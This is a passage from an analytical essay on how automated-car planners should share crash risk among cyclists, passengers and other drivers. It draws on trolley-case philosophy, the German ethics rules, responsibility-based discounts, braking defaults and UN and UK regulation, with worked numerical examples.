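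The critics later wrote a book about moral dilemmas and self-driving cars. According to Hölzer's (2025) review in *Enter Technico*, its message is that the public has to decide whom cars should save. This directly challenges the hope that careful sharing of risk makes such decisions unnecessary. At least in the worked emergency, a decision is still needed, because the car exposes either the cyclist or the two motorists to most of the risk, and whoever sets the weights determines which.

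### Risk from the other person's side

The planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated car. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the people around the car have different information. In their example, an automated car overtakes through a slower driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The planner uses the measured gap and the car's intended path, so it rates the manoeuvre as safe. The other driver, who has only just noticed the car, may feel in considerable danger.

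They criticise the earlier planner for ignoring differences in how badly each party would be hurt and in how well each can predict the other. The criticism about injury is unfair, since the planner's harm model accounts for each party's mass and for the difference between a cyclist and a driver. But the planner does not estimate what a cyclist expects the car to do, so the criticism about prediction is sound.

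The researchers make the car estimate how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do next. The car models each person's prediction of its position as a spread centred on the path it plans to take. A wide spread means that the person can't tell what the car will do, which raises that person's risk. As a result, the version that averages the car's risk with other people's accepted slightly more risk for the car and lowered theirs.

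In a merging scenario, the spread affected which gap the car chose. When the other drivers could predict the car well, it accelerated and merged into a narrow gap between the first two vehicles. When they were moderately or very uncertain about what it would do, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the second. A cyclist usually cannot see the car behind her, which makes it harder for her to predict, so a planner of this kind would tend to treat her risk as higher and give her more room.

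Considering the risk to others slowed the car only slightly. In the 547 T-junction scenarios, the version that averaged the risks travelled between 51.7 and 52.0 metres on average, compared with 52.3 metres for the selfish version. The version that counted only the risk to others did worst overall. It put its own car in much more danger without consistently making other people much safer than the averaging version did, so it was a poor way to reduce even the total risk. At the junctions it also travelled less far, and its average distance to the nearest vehicle was smaller than the selfish version's.

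The percentages for the averaging version describe changes in the risk that the planner calculates, and the study does not report how many collisions each version had. A planner that minimises a quantity will normally score better on that quantity. The two changes also have different starting points, so a rise of 8 per cent for the car and a fall of 20 per cent for others do not show how much risk shifted from others to the car. The averaging version did at least as well as the selfish one on combined risk in every comparison, which is more informative.

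The other vehicles in these 683 scenarios also follow fixed tracks. A driver's uncertainty about an automated car is dangerous mainly because she may react by, for example, braking sharply or swerving away. In the simulation she never reacts, so her uncertainty changes her calculated risk but cannot change whether anyone crashes. The researchers also had to choose the three levels of uncertainty by hand and apply the same level to every road user in a scenario, because models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. Their planner can take other people's view of the car into account and drive differently as a result, but researchers would have to test it among people who react to find out whether this makes anyone safer.

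## Rights, claims and responsibility for danger

A planner that shares out risk accounts for how much danger each person faces but, apart from a small responsibility term like the one in Geisslinger's planner, not for how they came to face it. Many people think this history matters. They would be less troubled by a car that hit someone who had run drunk into the road than by one that mounted the pavement and hit someone waiting for a bus. On this view, what a car may do to a person depends on whether she created the danger, whether she benefits from the trip, and whether the car would have to endanger her when she was not already at risk.

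Who benefits from a risk matters even when no crash is near. In the everyday version of the worked case, the close pass saves the passenger 20 seconds but exposes the cyclist, who gains nothing, to 9 millionths more risk than waiting would. Her claim is that other people's convenience is a poor reason to endanger her, so the designer should discount that convenience. If the penalty for the passenger's delay is halved, waiting scores 8 and the close pass still scores 12. This works better than halving the passenger's own risk on the grounds that he chose the trip. That change would give the wide pass the lowest score, with 11 against 11.5 for the close pass and 12 for waiting, and the oncoming driver, who also gains nothing, would bear 6 millionths of risk.

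### Letting a threat run and redirecting it

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the case of a runaway tram whose driver must choose between killing five people on his present track and killing one on a side track. She thought he should steer towards the one. She also thought that a surgeon must not kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients, although the numbers are the same. She explained the difference by arguing that we have a negative duty not to injure people and a weaker, positive duty to help them. The surgeon would breach the negative duty to fulfil the positive one. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible.

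Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, she lets five people die, and if she turns the tram onto a side track, she kills one man. Thomson at first thought she may turn it, which Foot's ranking of duties seems to forbid. A common explanation is that the bystander redirects an existing threat, while the surgeon creates a new one. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander must let the tram run. Suppose the bystander could also turn the tram onto herself. Morality doesn't require her to die for the five, and Thomson argued that if she would not sacrifice her own life, she may not sacrifice the life of the man on the side track.

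An automated car resembles the tram driver in that the car itself is the threat and injures whoever it hits. The engineer who wrote the planner months earlier is more like the bystander. In the worked emergency, both comparisons favour braking. The tram driver's duty is to do the least injury, and braking has the lower total, 12 against 14. For the bystander, Thomson's later view rules out turning the danger onto the oncoming driver, whatever the totals are. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* concludes that some constraint against doing harm must apply to these cars, but that its exact form is unsettled.

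### Involved and uninvolved people

The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White use Foot and Thomson to criticise the self-interest argument for minimising harm, which relies on people not knowing who they will be in a crash. They point out that the same reasoning supports John Harris's survival lottery, a thought experiment in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person whenever the organs would save two or more patients. Most people find this monstrous, even though it raises everyone's chance of survival.

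One proposal keeps harm minimisation for people involved in a crash but gives uninvolved people extra protection. Under this proposal, a car must not drive into a roadside café to save people on the road, even if doing so would mean fewer deaths. A fixed limit like this also makes the car's behaviour easier for other drivers to predict and for investigators to assess after a crash.

A person can be "uninvolved" in two senses. In the causal sense, she is uninvolved if the car would miss her unless it took evasive action. In the second sense, which depends on the strength of her claim, she is uninvolved if she has not entered traffic, can reasonably expect to be safe where she is, and gets no benefit from automated cars. The second sense comes from a case of Thomson's in which the five people on the main track are railway workers whose employer warned them of the danger and paid them extra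 for it. The person on the side track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there and assured of safety. If the mayor is at the switch, he should not turn the tram onto the side track.

The oncoming driver in the emergency is uninvolved in the causal sense but involved in the claim-based sense, because he chose to drive. This makes no difference with the original numbers, since the car brakes either way. But if braking exposed the cyclist to a risk of 15 thousandths instead of 10, the total would be 17 for braking and 14 for swerving. The car would still have to brake under the causal sense, but could swerve to minimise harm under the claim-based one. Hübner and White don't choose between the two senses, so their proposal settles the café case more firmly than the head-on case.

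Probabilities also make the causal sense harder to apply. The car might hit the oncoming driver even if it brakes, so he was already in some danger.

### The German Ethics Code

Germany turned some of these ideas into official guidance. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister and chaired by a former constitutional judge, drew up 20 rules. According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017. An Act of 2021 gave some of them legal force.

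Under the rules, designers should above all prevent dilemmas, through defensive driving and better brakes, sensors and roads. If a crash is unavoidable, preventing injury to people must take priority over preventing damage to property or animals. Rule 8 states that nobody can program a choice between human lives in a way that is beyond ethical question. In Germany, a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later find him not to blame. The commission doubted that engineers could turn such a judgement into a general rule in advance.

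Rule 9 covers unavoidable crashes and has four parts:

- The car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not.

The second and third parts are in tension. Suppose a car will hit three people if it stays in its lane and one if it swerves. Programming that reduces injuries would make it swerve, which looks very much like offsetting the one against the three.

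The commission's explanation depends on nobody knowing, when engineers write the program, whom it will harm. If the program reduces everyone's risk equally, it is in the interest of every road user, including those it later kills. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody and harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. But it then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and classifies every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. This is hard to follow, because a program consists of what the car will do in particular emergencies. A regulator who permits software that minimises the number of victims has therefore permitted the car to swerve into one person to save several.

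The best way to reconcile the second and third parts is to apply the third only among people who are already in danger and let the second protect everyone else. The commission considered a similar approach. It thought it might be reasonable to require the action that loses the fewest lives when several are already under threat, but its members could not agree and it called for further study. Even on this reading, someone has to decide who was already in danger, which can be difficult, as in the case of the oncoming driver.

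The condition about equal measure is also hard to meet. Suppose human drivers in the example emergency brake half the time and swerve half the time, which gives the cyclist an average risk of 6 thousandths and each motorist 3.5. A car that always brakes lowers the total risk from 13 to 12 but raises the cyclist's to 10, so people who only ever cycle would be worse off.

The commission's principles about passengers can also conflict. It says that nobody may impose a duty on passengers to sacrifice their own lives, and that passengers must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission imagines a car on a hillside road that can either drive over the cliff or head towards children playing in the road. If the children count as uninvolved, one principle rules out hitting them and the other rules out requiring the passenger to die. The commission uses the case to question whether software should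 make such decisions in advance, but the car will do something even if its engineers never considered it.

### Numbers and everyone's interests

Some philosophers want to take account of how many people are in danger without offsetting people against one another. In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) compares four algorithms for crashes in which somebody will die: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for survival, and recognise everyone's interests. Scharding defends the last, arguing that killing the smaller group because of numbers alone disrespects the individuals in it. An algorithm that recognises everyone's interests will probably still kill fewer people, but for a different reason.

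Lotteries are a familiar way to give each person's interest some influence. In the emergency, swerving would reduce the cyclist's risk by 8 thousandths, while braking would reduce the passenger's and the oncoming driver's by 5 thousandths each. A planner that chose at random in proportion to these stakes would brake 10 times in 18. The cyclist's overall risk would then be 6.4 thousandths and the motorists' 3.2 each. Total risk would be 12.9 thousandths, compared with 12 if the car always braked. The people around the car would also be unable to anticipate what it would do, which is a serious drawback when they have to react.

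### Ethical Valence Theory

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) build claims into a planner. Everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank for how acceptable the public would find it to put that person first. The planner chooses a manoeuvre by applying a rule, called a moral profile, to these claims and valences.

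The planner first checks for a dilemma. It has duties not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey traffic rules. If at least one action satisfies all three, it drives normally. Otherwise, it calculates the harm to each person in each possible collision:

harm = c × Δv

Δv is the person's change in velocity, and c is a vulnerability factor equal to 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a serious injury. If p is 10 per cent, c is about 1.11, and if p is 50 per cent, c is 2. The planner assumes that a car does not slow down when it hits a pedestrian, so it calculates no harm to the car's passengers.

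Because manoeuvres can also go wrong, the planner in most cases assigns each one an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of ending in each neighbouring path, then averages the harm over these outcomes. It classes a crash as severe when the change in speed exceeds 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, or 7.78 metres per second for a frontal crash between vehicles.

The valences come from a ranking. In the published example, pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young vehicle passengers, old vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians, and adult vehicle passengers. The researchers based this order on surveys of whom people would spare. They acknowledge that it breaks the German rule against distinguishing people by age, and note that ranking people only by type of road user might comply. The order also, oddly, places a belted teenager in a car above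 an adult on foot.

In the simulation, the car could hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall, and it followed one of two profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless the danger to its own passengers is severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless the danger to anyone with a higher valence is severe.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
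|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the planner rated every option as severe. The altruistic profile therefore switched to protecting the passengers, whose expected harm was 2.5 if the car hit the pedestrian and 12.6 if it hit the wall. The egoistic profile switched to protecting the people who ranked higher. At the lower speed, the planner rated hitting the pedestrian or the wall as less than severe, so each profile kept its original priority.

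The names of the profiles are thus a poor guide to what the car will do. The same thing happens in the worked emergency if the cyclist ranks highest and a harm of 0.5 or more counts as severe. Swerving could do the passenger a harm of 0.6, so the altruistic car brakes and leaves the cyclist with a risk of 10 thousandths. Any collision would severely hurt the cyclist, so the egoistic car must minimise her risk, and it swerves. A buyer would probably expect the altruistic car to be the one that swerves.

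The thresholds also create sharp reversals. Under the altruistic rule, a car that would hit the wall at 7.7 metres per second steers into the wall, but one that would hit it at 7.9 may hit the pedestrian instead. The simulation covers one scene at two speeds and assumes perfect knowledge of everyone's position, so it shows how the rules work but is little evidence of whether they would make anyone safer. Its harm figures are also doubtful. At the higher speed, the harm to a pedestrian struck by the car is almost the same as the harm to a passenger who hits the wall (15.7 and 15.8), although the passenger is protected by a seat belt and a crumple zone.

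Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, extend the theory to normal driving. The planner multiplies the cost of coming close to someone by a weight based on that person's valence, so it slows down or leaves more room for people with stronger claims. The title reflects their view that a car does no moral reasoning and that its designers are responsible for the rules. They set out three for dilemmas:

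- A contractarian rule, inspired by Rawls, keeps the car within the traffic code and away from uninvolved people, such as pedestrians on the pavement. It then minimises the largest expected harm, as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold.
- A utilitarian rule minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm, with each person's harm multiplied by a valence weight.
- An egalitarian rule also multiplies each person's harm by a measure of how unequal it is, so very uneven outcomes cost more.

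The chapter reports no tests of these rules. The utilitarian rule also drops part of the original theory, which compared individuals one at a time so that many people's claims could not add up against one person's. It uses a weighted sum instead, so a valence becomes another weight in a cost function.

### Why responsible people might bear more of the risk

Evans and colleagues mention that a valence could reflect liability. Kauppinen makes liability central in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* In his main example, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a lorry. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop. She can hit the three or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven, even though doing so would put fewer lives at risk, because the students, not Sven, created the danger.

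In a second example, the three are marathon runners. Misleading signs have sent them onto an open road that they reasonably believe is closed to traffic. They cause the danger just as the students do, but they could not have known that they would. Kauppinen therefore thinks that their claims are as strong as the bystander's and that the driver should steer towards the one bystander. On his account, a person is responsible only if she acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that she might create a dangerous situation, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden.

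The argument distinguishes two kinds of bad luck. The students took a gamble and lost, while Sven would suffer for a gamble that other people took. If someone has to suffer for a choice, it is fairer that the person who made it does. Kauppinen turns this into a presumption that anyone who can should shift risk from people who are not responsible for the danger to those who are, ideally in proportion to their responsibility. Other considerations, such as a parent's duty to a child, can override this presumption.

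Kauppinen also argues that a passenger in a well-maintained automated car is slightly responsible if it careers towards a sunbather in a park, because she knows, or should know, that it may endanger others, and she usually had alternatives. A human driver in her place might be allowed to save herself, but the programmer has no special tie to the passenger and should direct most of the risk towards her. Since her responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering the passenger and a 1/5 chance of endangering the sunbather.

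Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin deny that the passenger is responsible at all, arguing that a passenger whose car crashes did nothing different from any other passenger and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck excuses her from blame but doesn't determine who should bear the harm from a risk she chose to create. This reply is more convincing when the passenger is taking a pleasure trip than when she cannot drive and has no other way to reach a hospital. Kauppinen's third condition allows for that difference.

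Some evidence suggests that ordinary people reason like this when they have to explain themselves. For *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people about crash dilemmas and then used a group discussion to look for a consensus. The participants wanted the car to confine harm to the responsible party, by default its user, but to be able to transfer the harm to whoever had created the danger. They also wanted the car to behave predictably, and strongly opposed priorities based on age. Larger surveys have mostly found support for minimising harm, and Saarinen suggests that people may favour age-based priorities only when nobody asks them to defend their answers. Five interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, but the suggestion is worth testing on a larger group.

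### The emergency with a discount

A planner could put responsibility into numbers by counting only half of a responsible person's risk. The totals below are in thousandths.

| Who is responsible | Brake | Swerve | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 14 | Brake |
| Oncoming driver, for speeding | 11.5 | 11 | Swerve |
| Cyclist | 7 | 13 | Brake |
| Passenger, for choosing the trip | 11.5 | 11 | Swerve |

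The discount makes no difference when the cyclist is at fault, because the car would have braked anyway. It reverses the choice when the oncoming driver is at fault, but only by a margin of half a point, and the car would still brake at any discount below 40 per cent. The reversal also raises the passenger's risk from 1 to 6 thousandths, because the planner has discounted the risk of the driver he would collide with.

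The last row has the reverse problem. Kauppinen wants the passenger to bear risk in place of innocent people, but swerving also shifts risk onto an oncoming driver who may have done nothing wrong. If the passenger is only slightly responsible, a discount of one half is also too large.

A discount also gives less protection than the principle behind it. In the case of the three students, suppose everyone in the lorry's path would certainly die. If each student counts as half, they total 1.5 against 1 for Sven, so the planner would hit Sven. It would spare him only if the discount were more than two-thirds, or more than nine-tenths with ten students. Anyone who thinks Sven has a right not to be drawn into the danger needs a constraint rather than a discount.

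### Knowing who is at fault

A car has perhaps a second to determine who is responsible. It may detect a cyclist's fall but be unable to tell whether she was careless, hit a pothole, or panicked because the car was too close. Kauppinen concedes that telling the students from the marathon runners requires an understanding of other people's minds that vehicles lacked when he wrote, and he thinks this is too much to expect of them in the near future. He thinks humans are good at it, though a driver with a second to react may not be.

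One reply is that the car should consider only conduct it can observe. It can measure speed, and it can often tell that someone has run a red light or is driving on the wrong side of the road. The Turku participants' emphasis on legal responsibility also supports this approach. But the car would then treat the misdirected runners like the reckless students, since both break the same traffic rule.

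The planner could also scale the discount by its confidence. At 80 per cent confidence that the oncoming driver is responsible, a discount of one half becomes an average discount of 40 per cent, and braking and swerving tie at 11.6. Below 80 per cent, the planner brakes. This is reasonable, but it treats wrongly discounting an innocent person as no worse than failing to discount a responsible one. Someone who takes rights seriously would probably require much more than 80 per cent confidence before allowing the swerve.

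Kauppinen suggests two compromises. Society could accept some unjust injuries to reduce injuries overall, or it could require people to take over the driving in crowded places, which would probably mean more accidents. The second option doesn't work for driverless taxis. His rule about passengers is easier to apply, because the car can detect who is riding in it without inferring anyone's state of mind.

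### Discount or punishment

Even with perfect information, a car that gives less protection to people who break the rules can seem to punish them. Crossing against a red light normally earns a small fine, and no court would impose a risk of death for it. Evans and colleagues raise a similar worry about a car that spares motorcyclists who wear helmets at the expense of those who don't.

Kauppinen answers that being responsible for a danger is different from deserving to suffer. The students were only having fun, and nobody should want them hurt. The discount matters only because someone has to bear the danger, and a planner that still counts half of their risk will avoid them whenever it can do so safely. He adds that a code that ignored responsibility would weaken people's incentive to avoid creating danger. This prediction seems doubtful, since people already have a strong reason not to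 run into traffic and are unlikely to know how the planner weighs risk.

His answer limits what can count as fault, and the speeding in the worked emergency may not qualify. The emergency began when the cyclist fell. If the speeding driver neither contributed to the fall nor closed off an escape route by driving too fast, he did not create the danger, and discounting his risk would penalise him for an unrelated offence. His speed still matters because it makes a head-on crash more likely and more severe. If it raised the risks of that crash by more than about 6 per cent, the car would go back to braking even with the discount.

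The discount should also not apply in ordinary driving. Suppose the cyclist is riding without lights, and the penalty for delay is 0.4 a second, so that the car waits behind her when her risk is counted in full. Counting only half of her risk would lower the total penalty for the close pass from 12 to 7, but for waiting only from 11 to 10.5, and the car would squeeze past her to save 20 seconds. Kauppinen's principle does not support this, because it applies only when an accident has become inevitable, and here the car can wait.

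## Lawful driving, with braking as the emergency default

Working out who created a danger is hard for a car with a second to act, so some engineers and lawyers would avoid the question. They think the car should follow traffic law and meet a careful driver's duties, and if a crash threatens, it should brake in its lane instead of choosing between victims.

British rules give a fairly clear answer in the everyday version of the worked case. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph, and not to overtake where they might come into conflict with other road users. If the close pass leaves less room than that, the code advises against both passes while the other car approaches, so the car waits, and nobody has to decide how much the passenger's 20 seconds are worth. The car can pass widely once the oncoming lane is clear, and may even cross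 a solid white line to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less.

### The argument for braking

Hölzer argues for braking in his review of Paulo and Kirchmair's book. A car that brakes in its lane has less to predict and keeps more control than one that leaves it. Before changing course, a car has to estimate the extra risk to the people it would move towards. Its sensors may have missed some of them, and the others may react unpredictably. If the car also leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle.

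He also appeals to what law-abiding people can expect. He thinks that if a crash dilemma ever arises on a real road, somebody's unlawful behaviour will probably have caused it, and it seems wrong to weigh the lives of people who followed the rules against those of people who broke them. A car that stays in its lane doesn't have to identify the culprit. But this argument works only if the culprit is the person in front of the car. A cyclist who falls because of a pothole has broken no law, and braking still leaves her with ten of the twelve units of risk.

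Hölzer discloses that he works on automated driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz. He wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and states that the views are his own. A braking default would suit a carmaker, since it is simpler to build and test than a planner that compares victims. In the worked emergency, it is also best for the customer, whose risk is 1 in 1,000 if the car brakes and 6 in 1,000 if it swerves. Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's cars would put their occupants first, and retracted this after an outcry. A braking default could often put occupants first without anyone announcing such a policy. The carmaker's interest in braking is a reason to want evidence from people outside the industry, though it doesn't refute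 Hölzer's argument.

The philosopher Rebecca Davnall, whose work Nyholm summarises, goes further and argues that if a car's brakes work and somebody is within its stopping distance, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Her argument is more convincing at low speeds. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and must move 2 metres sideways to clear an obstacle. At 10 m/s, it needs 6.3 metres to stop and 8.9 metres to swerve. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres to stop but only 17.9 metres to swerve. The distances are equal at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h.

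A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from an obstacle, would therefore hit it at about 9 metres per second if it only braked, but would miss it if it swerved. This calculation leaves out Hölzer's concerns that the car must straighten up after swerving and that something may be in the next lane. He recommends braking as the default only until engineers can manage such uncertainties.

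### Legal conditions for swerving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways and similar roads. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it and date its entry into force to January 2021. Hölzer cites the version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* that took effect in January 2023. It lets a car swerve to avoid an imminent collision only if the manoeuvre meets three conditions:

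| Condition | Worked emergency | Same emergency, empty oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| At least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users | No (14 against 12) | Yes (2 against 11) |
| Causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path | Doubtful (1 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming driver) | Probably |
| Does not force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably | Depends on how close the oncoming driver is | Yes |

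The swerve fails the first condition, so the car brakes. The comparison is only an analogy, because the regulation applies to roads that ban cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. If there were no oncoming driver, the swerve would easily pass, assuming that leaving the lane added no other danger. But the regulation would permit the swerve, not require it, so a manufacturer whose car always braked would still comply, even if the car hit a cyclist it could have steered round safely. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require the swerve.

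The first condition can also be read in two ways. In the earlier variant where braking exposes the cyclist to a risk of 15 thousandths, swerving has the lower total risk, so it would pass if "at least as safe" refers to everybody's combined risk. It would fail if the manoeuvre has to be at least as safe for each person, because swerving would still raise the risks to the passenger and the oncoming driver from 1 to 6 thousandths.

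Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving covers vehicles that need no human driver in their approved area. According to Hölzer, who uses an unofficial translation, it sets three requirements for the accident-avoidance system:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
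- If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, it may not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

In the emergency, both options endanger people, so the second requirement doesn't help to choose between them. The third stops the car from considering anyone's age. That leaves the duty to reduce harm, but the requirements don't specify whether this means reducing total harm, which favours braking, or the largest individual risk, which favours swerving. They also omit the 2017 Ethics Code's protection for people who had no part in creating the risk.

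Hölzer thinks the UN regulation and the Act have much the same effect, because a swerve can't be justified as reducing harm unless the car can foresee the result. Both do require evidence about the swerve, but the Act requires the same evidence about braking and contains no presumption in favour of either.

### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers often define good driving by comparison with a person. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, quote the British test for human drivers. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver.

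The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to software in Britain. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It treats a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

The UN is moving the same way. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules are split into two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, with amendments planned up to January 2029.

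Neither instrument governs cars on the road yet. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of Regulation 185, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. The other instrument depends on national action. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, says that each country is expected to start adopting all or part of such a regulation, or to explain why it cannot.

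Both instruments require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer submits a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, which an official or appointed assessor reviews. The instruments don't prescribe fixed tests. The system must also comply with traffic law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft of the global regulation under which the driving behaviour of the automated driving system "shall not cause a collision".

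This standard is good for judging a system's overall safety, but it doesn't settle what the car should do when the cyclist falls. Careful drivers react to such an event in different ways, and courts are lenient towards people who choose badly in a sudden emergency. In one of the careful-driver models in UN Regulation 157, the driver starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger and slows at up to about 7.6 m/s². This driver never steers, so the model doesn't show when a careful driver would steer.

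### Rules written for people

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) argue against simply programming the existing traffic rules into automated vehicles. Their analysis of German and European law, *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans*, describes a tension between current law and the way these vehicles choose trajectories. They point out that testing software that learns from experience requires a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour. Hölzer, who quotes them, adds that nobody has found one yet.

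Under the third UN condition, for example, a human driver roughly understands what it means to make somebody slow down "unmanageably", but a planner needs a numerical limit on the other vehicle's deceleration. With a limit of 3 m/s², it would reject many swerves that it would allow at 6 m/s², so whoever sets the limit decides how much danger the people in the next lane may face.

Even a numerical rule like a speed limit leaves a lot to the driver's judgement. Reed and colleagues note that driving at the limit in bad weather can still be careless. People also routinely break rules slightly, and the police usually either miss it or let it go. An automated car records its speed continuously, so the authorities could find every small breach. They would then have to either prosecute them all or write down how much lawbreaking they tolerate.

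Precise rules also have drawbacks. A fixed figure will be wrong in some situations that rule-makers didn't foresee, and a manufacturer can design to meet the figure without serving its purpose. Paulo and Kirchmair want rules that are specific enough to restrain companies' self-interest and loose enough to allow good technical solutions. Hölzer fairly complains that they don't explain how rules can do both, but his own article doesn't explain it either.

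### When breaking a traffic rule is right

Reed and colleagues, three of whom had served on the European expert group on driverless mobility, examined two kinds of rule-breaking. They drew on 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities and others to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales.

The first was speeding, which some respondents would never allow, because speed makes crashes more likely and more severe and because any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it briefly, for perhaps 5 or 10 seconds, so that a car could finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic. Opponents replied that the car should not have started such a manoeuvre, or should abandon it. This is sound advice for planning, but it doesn't help a car that is already alongside the cyclist and has no room to drop back. Nobody supported speeding just because a passenger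 wanted it.

The second was mounting the pavement. British law already excuses drivers who do this to save life or deal with a similar emergency. Most respondents would let an automated car do it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle past, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. Objectors worried about pedestrians who could not get out of the way, including blind people and young children, and about burst tyres and lamp posts.

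Reed and colleagues conclude that no list of exceptions could cover every case. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula for scoring behaviour that legislators would adopt after public consultation and revise as evidence came in. The car would break a rule when doing so scored better. Safety would come first, but the formula could also include features of the action and of the people involved. They admit that nobody had produced such a function. Until somebody does, the proposal mainly settles who should decide how the car behaves.

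Gerdes, who helped devise the ordered rules against collisions, later led work at Stanford, with Ford engineers, that starts from the legal duty of care. The car owes this duty to everyone on the road and normally fulfils it by obeying traffic law. Exceptional driving begins when someone else's breach puts the car on course for a crash. The car may then break a traffic rule to avoid it, for example by crossing a double yellow line, provided it doesn't breach its duty to a third person.

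The two proposals can conflict. Suppose again that braking exposes the cyclist to a risk of 15 thousandths. A goal function that minimised total risk would make the car swerve. Under the duty of care, the car should not lower the total risk by steering into the path of an oncoming driver who has done nothing wrong. Both proposals would let the car cross an empty lane to save the cyclist.

A car also needs to recognise when it has no good reason to break a rule. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove round it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes in the first months of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had updated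 its software to deal with the problem. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, carried out as a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

The rule applies even when no child is visible, because a child may step out from behind the bus. A planner that weighed the delay against the risk it could measure would sometimes drive past, and would seem right nearly every time. The facts above don't show that Waymo's software did this, and it may have misread the bus or its signals. Either way, no emergency excused these passes, which happened despite good general safety figures and continued after the first fix. A rule like this one is better implemented as a constraint than as a penalty.

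### Are crash dilemmas a useful guide?

If lawful driving and braking cover nearly everything, trolley cases may seem a waste of philosophers' time. One common complaint is that such cases won't happen. Nyholm cites Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid it has too little control to choose.

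Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a case can be useful without being realistic. The ideal gas law describes gases that don't exist, yet it helps physicists understand real ones. Similarly, an artificial case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

Keeling's own example involves a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, leaving the motorcyclist to hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If so, minimising harm cannot be the only thing that matters, because more people die if the car brakes. The example supports part of the case for a braking default, since it suggests that a car need not hit one person to save others. It doesn't show that braking is right when the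 car itself is the threat, as it is to the fallen cyclist.

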